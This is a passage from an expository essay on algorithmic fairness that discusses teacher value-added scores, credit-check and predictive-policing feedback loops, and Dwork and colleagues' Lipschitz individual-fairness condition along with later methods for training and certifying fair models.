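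Gilbert and colleagues found that the choice of test questions adds further error. A teacher may be better at teaching proportions than geometry, so her score depends on how many questions the test has on each. Across 16 sets of American test results, ignoring this effect overstated the scores' reliability by 0.09 on average, though by much less when the test was long. Chance can also put a teacher on the wrong side of the average. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models?* (Schochet and Chiang, 2013) estimated that comparisons of a teacher with the average would be wrong about 35 percent of the time with one year of data and 25 percent with three.

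"Laughable" is still too strong. The Florida figures are low but not close to zero, although Collins, who is usually skeptical of O'Neil, accepts her account and writes that there was almost no correlation between a teacher's scores in one year and the next. Isenberg and Hock also cite a Los Angeles experiment by Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger, in which principals formed classes and the researchers randomly assigned them to teachers. Teachers' earlier value-added scores predicted whose students would do better, so the scores had measured more than which teachers had easy classes. However, the principals had all volunteered, and other schools may assign students differently.

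A district can use a score like this to judge that one group of 50 teachers is probably better than another. But the score is a poor basis for half of the decision to fire a particular teacher after one bad year. McCaffrey and colleagues found that averaging two years of scores made them much more stable, which would have been an easy improvement.

Even so, noise alone is unlikely to explain what happened to Wysocki. If she was as good as her observers thought, it would have taken extremely bad luck to put her near the bottom. The inflated tests would explain the result better. The observers may also have valued things the tests did not measure.

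### Houston's teachers go to court

Teachers in Houston had a stronger complaint about secrecy. Their district bought its scores from the software company SAS, which would not reveal its program even to the district. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. By then the district had announced that it wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, ratings it based on the value-added score.

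In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the union's main claim to go forward. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and so risked losing their jobs by mistake without due process. The district never checked SAS's work. The union's expert, who saw far more of the code than any teacher could, could not reproduce the scores. When a teacher did find an error, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

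Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because experts dispute whether a value-added score detects good teaching, while nobody seriously disputes that a urine test can detect cocaine.

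The judge rejected the union's claim that using the scores was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results." He did not rule that the scores were inaccurate, and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that there was pretty good evidence that they were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The remaining dispute was whether a teacher could check the calculation.

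The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of value-added scores to fire Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016.

Publishing the formula, as D.C. did, would not have fully answered Smith's objection. A value-added score compares one teacher's students with everyone else's, so a teacher who wants to verify it also needs the other students' data. A district can't simply hand over that data because of student privacy, but it could have an independent auditor recalculate disputed scores if it was willing to pay.

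### Whether D.C.'s schools improved

O'Neil argues that the D.C. system offered no way to tell whether it had fired the right teachers, but economists did find ways to investigate. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers whose overall ratings fell just short of "effective", which put them at risk of dismissal, with teachers who had just reached it. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so any later difference probably came from the threat. Threatened teachers were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, and those who stayed improved their ratings by 0.27 standard deviations. Some of that improvement may reflect teachers learning what the raters wanted to see, because Dee and Wyckoff measured it with IMPACT's own ratings.

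In *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (2017), Melinda Adnot, Thomas Dee, Veronica Katz and colleagues examined how students did after teachers left. When a teacher with a low rating left, students' later results rose by 0.21 of a standard deviation in math and 0.14 in reading. These are large gains for schools, and they directly answer O'Neil's question. On average, the teachers D.C. pushed out were worse than their replacements.

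The gains don't vindicate the value-added score in particular, because few D.C. teachers had one and IMPACT also used classroom observations. Education Next's *Behind the Headline* (2012) noted that the district was reducing the weight of test scores a year after Wysocki's dismissal. Dee, Wyckoff and Jessalynn James later studied the years from 2013 to 2017, and the University of Virginia's *Study: DC Public School's Teacher Evaluation System Continues to Improve Teacher Workforce* reports that the incentives still had an effect. So a district may be able to get much of the benefit while giving the noisiest part of the rating less weight.

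Other places have had less success. Joshua Bleiberg, Eric Brunner, Erica Harbatkin and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Teacher Evaluation on Achievement and Attainment* that the evaluation reforms states across the country made in the same period had, on average, no effect on students' test results. According to Gilbert and colleagues, 15 states still used value-added models to hold schools or teachers accountable as of 2018.

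D.C.'s program could raise students' results on average and still cause some good teachers to be fired. Those gains did not help Wysocki, and granting her appeal would not have prevented them.

### A bad credit score and a lost job

Wysocki's low score did not lead to further low scores. A school in an affluent part of northern Virginia hired her within days, so, as O'Neil points out, a good teacher moved from a poor school to a rich one. O'Neil nevertheless calls the D.C. system a feedback loop, because the firing of 206 "bad" teachers seemed to prove that it was finding bad teachers. This loop results from a failure to check the results, which a district can correct.

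O'Neil's example of employers' credit checks is a loop in the fuller sense, because one bad score helps to cause the next. Some employers look at applicants' credit records, on the theory that people who pay their bills promptly will also come to work on time. Someone who has fallen behind on her bills after an illness is less likely to get a job, and without one she falls further behind and her credit gets worse. O'Neil calls this "a downward spiral".

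How far down the spiral goes depends on two numbers. Let h be how much a good credit score raises someone's chance of having a job, and j how much having a job raises the chance of a good score a year later. Suppose two people are alike except that one has a good score and the other has just lost hers because of a hospital bill. If h is 0.3, the second person's chance of having a job is 30 percentage points lower. If j is 0.5, her chance of a good score next year is lower by half of that, or 15 points. The gap between them in the chance of a good score has shrunk from 100 points to 15.

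Each further year multiplies the gap by h × j. The table compares this case with a much harsher one, where h is 0.75 and j is 0.85.

| Years since the setback | Gap in the chance of a good score, h = 0.3 and j = 0.5 | The same gap, h = 0.75 and j = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 points | 100 points |
| 1 | 15 points | 64 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 41 points |
| 3 | less than 1 point | 26 points |

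In this model the gap can't grow. A good score can't raise anyone's chance of a job by more than 100 percentage points, so neither h nor j can exceed 1, and their product is below 1 unless credit alone decides who works and work alone decides who has good credit. The loop slows recovery and may cost someone years of wages, but it does not by itself make her disadvantage permanent.

A gap between groups lasts only if something keeps adding to it. Suppose one group has few savings, so that every year unexpected bills lower its members' chance of a good score by 10 points compared with everyone else's. Each year's 10 points add to whatever remains of the earlier ones, and the gap settles at 10/(1 − h × j), which is about 12 points in the mild case and 28 in the harsh one. In the harsh case, the credit checks nearly triple the effect of having few savings, but there would be no lasting gap if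 the two groups had the same savings.

Real credit records keep past events for longer than the model does. In the United States, most missed payments stay on a credit report for seven years, and some bankruptcies for ten. Unpaid debts also grow. Collins describes a person whom a score wrongly labels a poor risk. She then has to borrow from an expensive payday lender, and the cost gets her into trouble. By then she is a bad risk, and anyone who checks the prediction will find that it came true.

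The best studies disagree about whether the employment loop is mild or harsh. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Will Dobbie, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Neale Mahoney and colleagues (2020) used the fact that American credit bureaus delete one type of bankruptcy after seven years and another after ten. When the bureaus deleted a bankruptcy, people's credit scores jumped and they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings did not change. That would make h close to zero, at least for people whose bankruptcy was already seven years old.

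In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018), Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman use a change in how long Swedish credit bureaus kept records of missed payments to study people who had borrowed from pawnshops. An extra year with a bad record reduced employment by 3 percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000. This is a serious loss for a pawnshop borrower, but the employment effect is much smaller than the 30-point effect in the mild case above, so a loop of this strength would die out very quickly unless something else kept it going.

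### What happened when states banned the checks

By the mid-2010s about ten American states had restricted employers' use of credit reports. If O'Neil is right, these restrictions should help people with bad credit, and they seem to have helped some of them. Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that employment rose by 2.3 to 3.3 percent in the neighborhoods with the lowest credit scores.

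But employers still wanted a way to choose between applicants. Clifford and Shoag found that after a ban, job advertisements asked for more education and experience. Black workers and people under 22 ended up relatively worse off. So did people with below-average but not terrible credit, who may have lost jobs to applicants with better résumés.

In *Deleting a Signal* (2016), Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson reported that the bans made black job-seekers roughly 7 to 15 percent less likely to find work, and that those who did find it were more likely to lose it again. This is surprising, because black Americans have lower credit scores on average, so one would expect the bans to help them. Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that credit reports also help applicants who have good ones. An employer who can't see that a particular black applicant pays her bills may fall back on a guess about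 black applicants in general, and hire fewer of them. Employers may have plenty of other information about white applicants, and so may need their credit reports less.

Employers may also have advertised fewer jobs. In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022), Kristle Cortés, Andrew Glover and Murat Tasci found that job postings fell by 5.5 percent in the occupations that the bans covered, compared with exempt ones. The fall was larger in counties where many people had poor credit.

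In the model, a ban sets h to zero for credit scores but gives more weight to whatever employers use instead. If they use degrees, an applicant without one can't make up for it by paying her bills. O'Neil argues against credit checks as if a law could remove them and leave the rest of hiring unchanged. The evidence suggests that before banning them, a legislature should ask what employers will look at next and who will do badly on it.

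### Police patrols and the crimes they find

A feedback loop can last longer when the institution collects its own evidence. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. If the police send 60 percent of their patrols to the first district and discover crimes only where they patrol, 60 percent of the new crimes they discover will be there, so the false difference never shrinks. If they send every patrol to the district with the longer record, the difference grows each day. The credit gap faded because h × j was less than 1, but the corresponding factor here is 1 or more.

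Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated how predictive policing can reinforce its own predictions in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that told police where to expect crime, on Oakland's records of drug crimes. A national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in poor, largely nonwhite neighborhoods. The algorithm would have sent police to those neighborhoods repeatedly. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would discover extra crime wherever they went, the algorithm predicted a higher and higher likelihood of crime in the places it had originally chosen.

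This was a computer experiment, and PredPol said it did not use its software to predict drug crimes. The company worked mainly with offenses such as burglary, which victims report whether or not a police car is nearby. In her book, O'Neil is much less worried about predicting burglaries than about predicting vagrancy and small-scale drug dealing, which go unrecorded unless an officer sees them.

Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler, Scott Neville and colleagues (2018) modeled predictive policing mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model is an urn with a ball for each recorded crime, colored by which of two districts it happened in. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district that matches its color. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that color. When one district has even slightly more crime than the other, almost all the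 balls eventually have its color, and nearly every patrol goes there. Including crimes that residents report slows this process but does not stop it.

The same paper proposes that the police leave some of the crimes they discover out of their records, and leave out more from the district they patrol more. If 70 percent of patrols go to the first of two districts, the police should count only 30 percent of the crimes they discover there and 70 percent of those they discover in the second. Each district then contributes the same fraction of its crime to the records, 0.7 × 0.3 for the first and 0.3 × 0.7 for the second. The urn gradually comes to match the real crime rates. The correction works because the police know where they sent their patrols. Employers, however, have no record of how the workers they rejected would have performed.

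*The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, by Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021), later raised doubts about whether victims' reports are safe to use. It describes simulations based on Bogotá, where victims in some districts are much less likely to go to the police than in others. In the simulations, a program that learned only from victims' reports sent too few patrols to districts with low reporting rates and too many elsewhere. The neglected districts were harmed by a lack of protection, the opposite of the over-policing that worried O'Neil.

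The main field experiment found no sign that the software made arrests more biased. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, 2018) described a trial in Los Angeles in which police followed the algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's on others, chosen at random. The racial makeup of the people arrested was about the same on both kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. The analysts also used the same department's crime records as the algorithm, so both maps could have had the same bias. Still, it is the relevant comparison for a police force deciding whether to replace its analysts with software.

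The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. That year Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup examined 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. A police captain there told them that the department had rarely used the software, if at all. If the officers ignored the predictions, the feedback loop never started in Plainfield.

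## Treating similar people similarly: the Lipschitz condition

The D.C. schools treated nearly identical teachers very differently when they threatened those just below "effective" with dismissal and left those just above it alone. Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition rules out such jumps by requiring that people who are nearly alike for the purpose of a decision have nearly the same chances of each outcome.

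### The definition

The condition needs a set of people, V, and a set of outcomes, A. The outcomes could be "approve" and "refuse", or every card in Capital One's range. It also needs a similarity metric, d, where d(x, y) measures how different any two people x and y are for the decision at hand. The classifier, M, gives each person a probability for each outcome. Mx is x's full list of probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of approval and a 30 percent chance of refusal.

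The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The name comes from Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician who studied functions that can't change too fast. Many later papers multiply d by a constant, L, which is 1 in the original.

The metric can't be negative, it must be the same in both directions, and everyone is at distance zero from herself. Two different people can also be at distance zero, and then they must get identical chances. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, lecture notes for a Harvard course, add the usual requirement that the distance from x to z can't be greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. Dwork's group doesn't strictly need this requirement, because the Lipschitz condition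 has the same effect. If x is 0.1 from y and y is 0.3 from z, then the chances of x and z can differ by at most 0.4, even if their distance in the metric is 0.9.

The inequality only limits how differently a lender may treat people. A lender that refuses everybody satisfies it, and so does one that ignores the applications and tosses a coin. Satisfying the inequality therefore doesn't show that a score is accurate or that anyone has been treated well.

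### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the probabilities of each outcome and halves the sum:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of three credit cards. One visitor's chances of seeing each card are 50, 30 and 20 percent, and another's are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.1. This is also the largest difference between the two visitors' chances of seeing a card from any given set. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is the difference between two people's chances of approval.

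Total variation never exceeds 1, so the Lipschitz condition doesn't limit how differently two people at distance 1 or more can be treated. Whoever designs the metric therefore has to scale it so that the distance between very similar people is close to 0 and the distance between very different people is close to 1.

The alternative compares ratios. It takes the natural logarithm of P(a)/Q(a) for each outcome, ignores the sign, and keeps the largest:

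D(P, Q) = max |ln(P(a)/Q(a))|

If two people are 0.1 apart, no outcome can be more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely for one as for the other. This measure has no upper limit, so the metric doesn't have to fit between 0 and 1. A distance of 3 allows a roughly twentyfold difference, which is a very weak constraint.

The ratio version is better for rare and serious outcomes. Suppose a bank's software freezes the accounts of one customer in a thousand from one neighborhood and one in a hundred from another. The total variation distance between these customers is only 0.009, which almost any metric would permit. Under the ratio version the distance is 2.3, because one is ten times as likely to lose access to her money. In ordinary lending, though, the ratio version means that if one applicant has any chance of a loan, everyone at a finite distance from her must have some chance too,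 so the lender can't completely rule out any of them. Total variation suits loan approvals better, since a difference of five percentage points means much the same whether the chances are around 40 percent or around 60.

### Why a fair classifier needs a lottery

A sharp cut-off gives people on one side a chance of 1 and people on the other side a chance of 0. The total variation distance between those outcomes is 1, so the Lipschitz condition allows a cut-off to separate two people only if the distance between them is at least 1.

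Suppose the metric is the difference between two credit scores divided by 100. The woman who scored 652 when the bank required 660 is then 0.08 away from an applicant with exactly 660, so their chances of a loan may differ by at most 8 percentage points. The cut-off makes them differ by 100 points. Moving it doesn't help, because it will always fall between two people with similar scores. The bank could instead let the chance of approval rise steadily from 0 percent at a score of 600 to 100 percent at 700. She would then have a 52 percent chance and the other applicant 60 percent.

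Luck already decides many results near a cut-off, as D.C.'s noisy teacher scores showed, and a lottery at least spreads it evenly. Instead of drawing separately for each applicant, the bank could pick one cut-off at random between 600 and 700 each morning and apply it to all of that day's applicants. The woman's chance would still be 52 percent, and none of them would lose out to someone with a lower score. The condition allows both procedures because it restricts each person's chances, not how one person's result relates to another's.

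The condition also doesn't guarantee that similar people get the same result. On a morning when the bank draws 655, it will refuse her and approve her near-twin, just as before.

### The lender's best policy under the condition

Many classifiers satisfy the condition. To choose among them, the lender states its loss for each person and each outcome, and a computer finds the classifier with the lowest average expected loss. This is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimize and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

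Take three applicants, with d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.3 and d(A, C) = 0.4, and use total variation.

| Applicant | Lender's gain from approval | Chance without the condition | Best chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the condition, the lender approves only A and gains 1. With it, the lender can raise A's chance of approval to 0.1 while B and C stay at zero. After that, any increase for A requires an equal increase for B. This still pays, because the lender gains 1 for each unit of A's chance and loses 0.5 for each unit of B's. When A reaches 0.4 and B reaches 0.3, C is as far behind as the metric allows. Any further increase would raise C's chance as well, and the lender would lose 1.5 for every 1 it gained. The lender therefore stops there, with an expected gain of 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

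The condition has cost the lender three quarters of its profit, and A, its only good customer, will probably be refused. Without a lottery, the lender would have to approve all three or none, and it would approve nobody because approving all three loses 0.5. It would also approve nobody if it kept the lottery and these distances but switched to the ratio version. B's chance would then have to be at least 90 percent of A's and C's at least 67 percent, so the expected losses on B and C would outweigh the gain on A.

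These figures depend heavily on d. A and B are almost the same under the metric, but the lender expects to make money on one and lose it on the other. If d(A, B) were 0.5 and d(A, C) were 0.8, the best chances would be 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the gain would rise to 0.65. The linear program can't determine whether the lender's 0.25 is due to fairness or to a bad metric.

The program also gets big, with about 50 million pairs to compare for 10,000 applicants, though the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of applicants. Procaccia and de Raaij point out a worse problem for a lender that wants a rule covering everyone who might ever apply. If each person is described by yes-or-no answers, every extra question doubles the number of possible people. A questionnaire with 54 such questions, the length of the LSI–R, allows about 18 quadrillion different sets of answers.

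### Who controls the metric, the data and the losses

Dwork and colleagues propose dividing the work between a vendor and a data owner. The vendor supplies the losses and doesn't have to explain them. The same metric can serve an advertiser looking for people with good credit and another looking for people with bad credit. The data owner runs the program, so the constraints apply even if nobody trusts the vendor. The metric should be public so that people can criticize and improve it. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organization might propose one.

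This would only partly reduce the secrecy that O'Neil complains about, because applicants could see which people count as similar but not why the lender prefers some to others. The data owner would also have to be trustworthy, and [x+1] would have had an obvious reason in that role to please its client, Capital One.

The vendor then acts on the outcomes it receives, for example by choosing which cards each of [x+1]'s groups will see. This later step can't violate the condition. Suppose two visitors' chances of landing in any set of groups differ by at most 0.1. The groups that see a particular card are one such set, so the visitors' chances of seeing that card also differ by at most 0.1. This holds for any rule Capital One uses to assign cards to groups, including a random one.

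The guarantee fails if the vendor uses other information about the person. If Capital One looked up a visitor's ZIP code itself and used it along with the group, it could treat two near-identical visitors as differently as it liked. The data owner therefore has to be the vendor's only source of information about the people it classifies, which is a demanding requirement for a bank.

Procaccia and de Raaij describe another definition of individual fairness, envy-freeness, that needs no metric. A classifier is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's chances to their own. This works well for advertisements, because people want different things, but it is no use for loans. Nearly every applicant wants a loan, so the bank would have to give all of them the same chance. The bank needs some account of how applicants differ to treat them differently and still call the result fair.

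### The link with privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork had worked on earlier, is a special case of the fairness condition. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes, after adding random noise to protect their privacy. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one patient's record may change the probability of publishing any given number by a factor of at most e^ε. The hospital chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

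Differential privacy is the Lipschitz condition applied to databases instead of people. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that appear in only one of them, and D is the ratio version. With ε = 0.1, databases that differ by one record are 0.1 apart, so no answer can be more than about 1.105 times as likely from one as from the other. If they differ by ten records, the limit is e, or about 2.7.

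The two settings differ in where the metric comes from. A hospital can count records, but a lender has nothing so simple to count.

The connection let Dwork and colleagues borrow a tool from privacy research, the exponential mechanism, which is much faster than the linear program. It replaces each person x with a randomly chosen stand-in y and treats x as if she were y. The probability of choosing y is proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so similar people are likelier stand-ins. In the example above, the mechanism would treat A as herself 39 percent of the time, as B 35 percent and as C 26 percent. (The formula needs a small repair. The weights add up to different totals for different people, which can make the ratios exceed the limit. Using d/2 in the exponent fixes this and leaves the results below intact.)

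The mechanism is accurate when it chooses a stand-in close to the real person. Its accuracy depends on the metric's doubling dimension, which roughly measures how many separate ways people can differ. This is the smallest k such that 2^k neighborhoods of half the radius can cover any neighborhood. If people differ only in their credit scores, they lie along a line, and two half-length intervals cover any interval, so k is 1. On a flat map, it takes seven circles of half the radius to cover a circle, so k is just under 3.

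If k is small and people aren't packed too closely together, the average distance to the stand-in stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of people. That limit rises at least exponentially with k. Some of this error is unavoidable. For every k of 2 or more, the paper constructs a set of people for whom any classifier of this kind that satisfies the ratio version makes an average error at least proportional to k.

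*The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (September 2026) supports the same conclusion. It considers a program that searches for the best scoring rule among those that give similar scores to people with similar features. In the worst case, the remaining error after T steps shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/m), where m is the number of features. Halving the error then takes twice as many steps with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten. Real data are often simpler than they look, but a company like [x+1], with thousands of pieces of information about each user, would still find the condition much harder to satisfy well than a lender that looks at five.

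### From a fixed list to new applicants

The linear program assigns chances only to the people on its list. A lender usually wants to learn a rule from past applicants and use it on future ones, but a rule that is fair to past applicants may not be fair to future ones. As Rothblum and Yona (2018) point out in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, a rule can discriminate against members of a small group and still look perfectly fair on the training data if no one from that group appears in the data.

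They also showed that insisting on perfect fairness can make an easy problem practically impossible. They built two metrics that no efficient program can tell apart, assuming standard cryptography works. Under one, every two people are at distance 1, so the condition restricts nothing, and a simple rule is both fair and always right. Under the other, each person has a hidden twin at distance zero whose correct label is the opposite of hers. A fair rule has to treat the twins alike, so it is wrong half the time. Because an efficient program can't tell which metric it has been given, one that must never be unfair has to allow for twins, and so does little better than guessing even when there are none. Rothblum and Yona admit that these metrics are contrived. The result rules out a method that works for every metric, but there could well be methods for sensible ones.

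Rothblum and Yona's solution is to tolerate some violations. A rule is approximately fair if, for all but a small fraction α of randomly chosen pairs, the two people's chances differ by no more than d(x, y) plus a small amount γ. A rule that is approximately fair on a large enough sample is also approximately fair, with some extra error in α and γ, for the population the sample came from. Halving both extra errors takes a sample sixteen times as large. Rothblum and Yona also found efficient methods for learning approximately fair rules of two common kinds, linear and logistic regression.

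Even a small α can leave some people unprotected. Among 10,000 applicants, an α of 1 percent permits about 500,000 bad pairs. Each applicant belongs to 9,999 pairs, so a lender could treat 50 people however it liked and still pass. Rothblum and Yona say that their guarantee doesn't protect single individuals or small groups. This is a serious limitation for a definition of individual fairness, since a complaint like Sarah Wysocki's is about a single person.

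Researchers still allow similar exceptions when they measure fairness. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) take every pair of people and divide the difference between their predictions by the distance between the two people. The condition requires the largest ratio to be at most 1, but they report the 99th percentile because it is more stable, which leaves out the worst 1 percent of pairs.

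### Training a model to be fair

Machine-learning engineers rarely solve the linear program. They train a model, often a neural network, and try to make it fairer during training, usually by altering a person's record in a way that shouldn't matter and checking whether the prediction changes. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, proved that a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L exactly when no alteration of size ρ, as measured by the metric, can change a prediction by more than L × ρ. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a 2026 review, likewise treats comparing a person with a copy of herself who belongs to another group as a special case of the condition.

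*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) presents a training method based on this idea, called SenSR. The method starts with a metric that ignores certain "sensitive directions" in the data, such as the differences between one first name and another. For each training example, the program searches for an example close to it under the metric on which the current model does as badly as possible. It then adjusts the model to do better on these hard cases, and repeats the process.

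They first tried it on a model that rates words as positive or negative. Names should be neutral, but an ordinary model rated typically white names far above typically black ones. The average gap was 7.01 in log-odds, roughly a thousandfold difference in the odds of a positive rating. SenSR cut the gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell only from 95 to 94 percent. It had learned its sensitive directions from a list of popular baby names in New York, without data on anyone's race. SenSR also nearly closed a gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food", though neither sentence contains a name. When the researchers used the test's own names to define the sensitive directions, the racial gap shrank further, to 0.11, but the gap between the cuisines was almost five times as large as with the baby names, so a model can do better on one fairness test without becoming fairer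 in other cases.

Their other experiment was closer to lending. They trained models on about 45,000 census records to predict who earned at least $50,000, then swapped "husband" and "wife" in the records. The prediction stayed the same for 84.8 percent of people with an ordinary model and 93.4 percent with SenSR. Balanced accuracy, which counts high and low earners equally, was lower with SenSR, at 78.9 percent compared with 82.9 percent.

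A simpler method in the same experiment shows how hard it is to remove redundant encodings. Before training, it removed race, gender and the combination of other data that best predicted gender. Changing a person's race or gender then never changed the prediction, but swapping "husband" and "wife" still changed it for 13 percent of people, hardly fewer than with the ordinary model.

SenSR trains the model to be both accurate and consistent on altered records. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) separates these goals. Its method looks for the altered record that changes the model's output most and adds a penalty for the size of the change. The engineer decides how heavily the penalty counts, and so how much accuracy to give up. Yurochkin and Sun tested the method on a filter for toxic comments that had learned to react to words such as "gay". They put 50 different identity terms into each comment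 and counted it as consistent only if the filter's verdict was the same every time. SenSeI raised the share of consistent comments from 62.1 to 77.3 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for SenSR, and lowered balanced accuracy from 80.7 to 79.1 percent. For more than a fifth of comments, the verdict still depended on which group they mentioned.

Making a model fairer doesn't always make it less accurate. Yurochkin and Sun trained models to guess people's occupations from 400,000 short biographies. With SenSeI, the share of guesses that stayed the same when pronouns were swapped rose from 94.2 to 97.7 percent, with no loss of accuracy. A pronoun adds little information about someone's job beyond what is in the rest of the biography.

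### Proving that a model is fair

These experiments measure how a model responds to particular changes, so they can miss other pairs of similar people whom it treats very differently. A certificate rules out such pairs because it is a mathematical proof that covers every possible change of a given size. Dwork and colleagues mention this use of their condition, and note that an auditor could check a classifier with data that the classifier never had.

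*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) presents a fast way to certify that a neural network treats similar people similarly. The method takes one applicant and draws a box around everyone the metric counts as similar to her. It then calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest outputs the network could give anyone in the box. If the two are close, the network is guaranteed to treat her much like the people similar to her. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

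Earlier methods tried to prove fairness for every conceivable input, including Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. Training a network with only 32 hidden units this way could take 12 hours on a powerful machine. Wicker and colleagues instead certify the average unfairness in the observed population and in any population similar enough to it, which allowed them to train networks with as many as 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop.

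On census data about income, Wicker and colleagues found that a network without the gender field predicted correctly 82.0 percent of the time, but the best bound they could prove on its average unfairness was 1.000, the maximum possible, which guarantees nothing. The network may have been fairer than that, but they couldn't prove it. Their strictest training method lowered the bound to 0.042 and accuracy to 72.5 percent, while a milder version gave a bound of 0.130 and 77.1 percent accuracy. The bounds also get looser as networks grow, even if the networks are no less fair, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use larger models than theirs.

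A lender might reasonably refuse to give up almost ten points of accuracy for a proof that it treats similar people similarly, and some of the borrowers it would misjudge as a result might object too.

### Finding the people a model treats inconsistently

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with an average of her neighbors' predictions, giving more weight to the closest neighbors. A large difference suggests that the model has treated her oddly. An auditor can use this to decide which applicants to look at again, which is hard to do with a list of unfair pairs. The measure extends one that other researchers proposed in 2025 for yes-or-no decisions, and Zhao and Ng use it to train models as well as to check them.

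They deliberately chose a weaker test because they think the pairwise condition is often too restrictive. If every pair of neighbors satisfies the Lipschitz condition, then everyone's difference from their neighbors' average is small, but the reverse isn't true. An applicant with a 50 percent chance of a loan, whose two equally close neighbors have chances of 10 and 90 percent, matches their average exactly, even though the model treats all three very differently.

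Applicants without close neighbors are a bigger problem. Zhao and Ng count each person as one of her own neighbors so that the calculation still works, but this automatically gives a perfect fairness result to someone who resembles nobody else. They recommend reporting how many such people there are. That is sensible, because a model has the least evidence about unusual applicants, and a careless auditor would record them as the most fairly treated.

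Even the pairwise test requires an auditor to decide how close two people must be before a difference in their treatment counts as unfair. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) reports that most work has concentrated on improving the metric and left this tolerance unspecified or different for each method, which makes evaluations inconsistent. In their lecture notes, Procaccia and de Raaij describe the same problem across the field. They write that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness in the past decade without agreeing on one, and that this has slowed the use of fair systems in practice.

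## When similar treatment produces equal results for groups

Statistical parity, which requires groups to get each outcome equally often, is among the simplest of those definitions. To define it formally, Dwork and colleagues use total variation distance again. Call the groups S and T. Let μ_S be the average of the chances that the classifier gives to members of S, and μ_T the same average for T. The classifier satisfies statistical parity up to a bias of ε if

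D(μ_S, μ_T) ≤ ε

For a yes-or-no decision, the left side is the difference between the two approval rates. The bank that approved 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other has a bias of 0.3, while exact parity would mean a bias of 0.

Under parity, groups S and T get every outcome equally often, so knowing which credit card a visitor saw gives no information about the visitor's group, even if the formula used many clues about race (redundant encodings).

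### What parity allows

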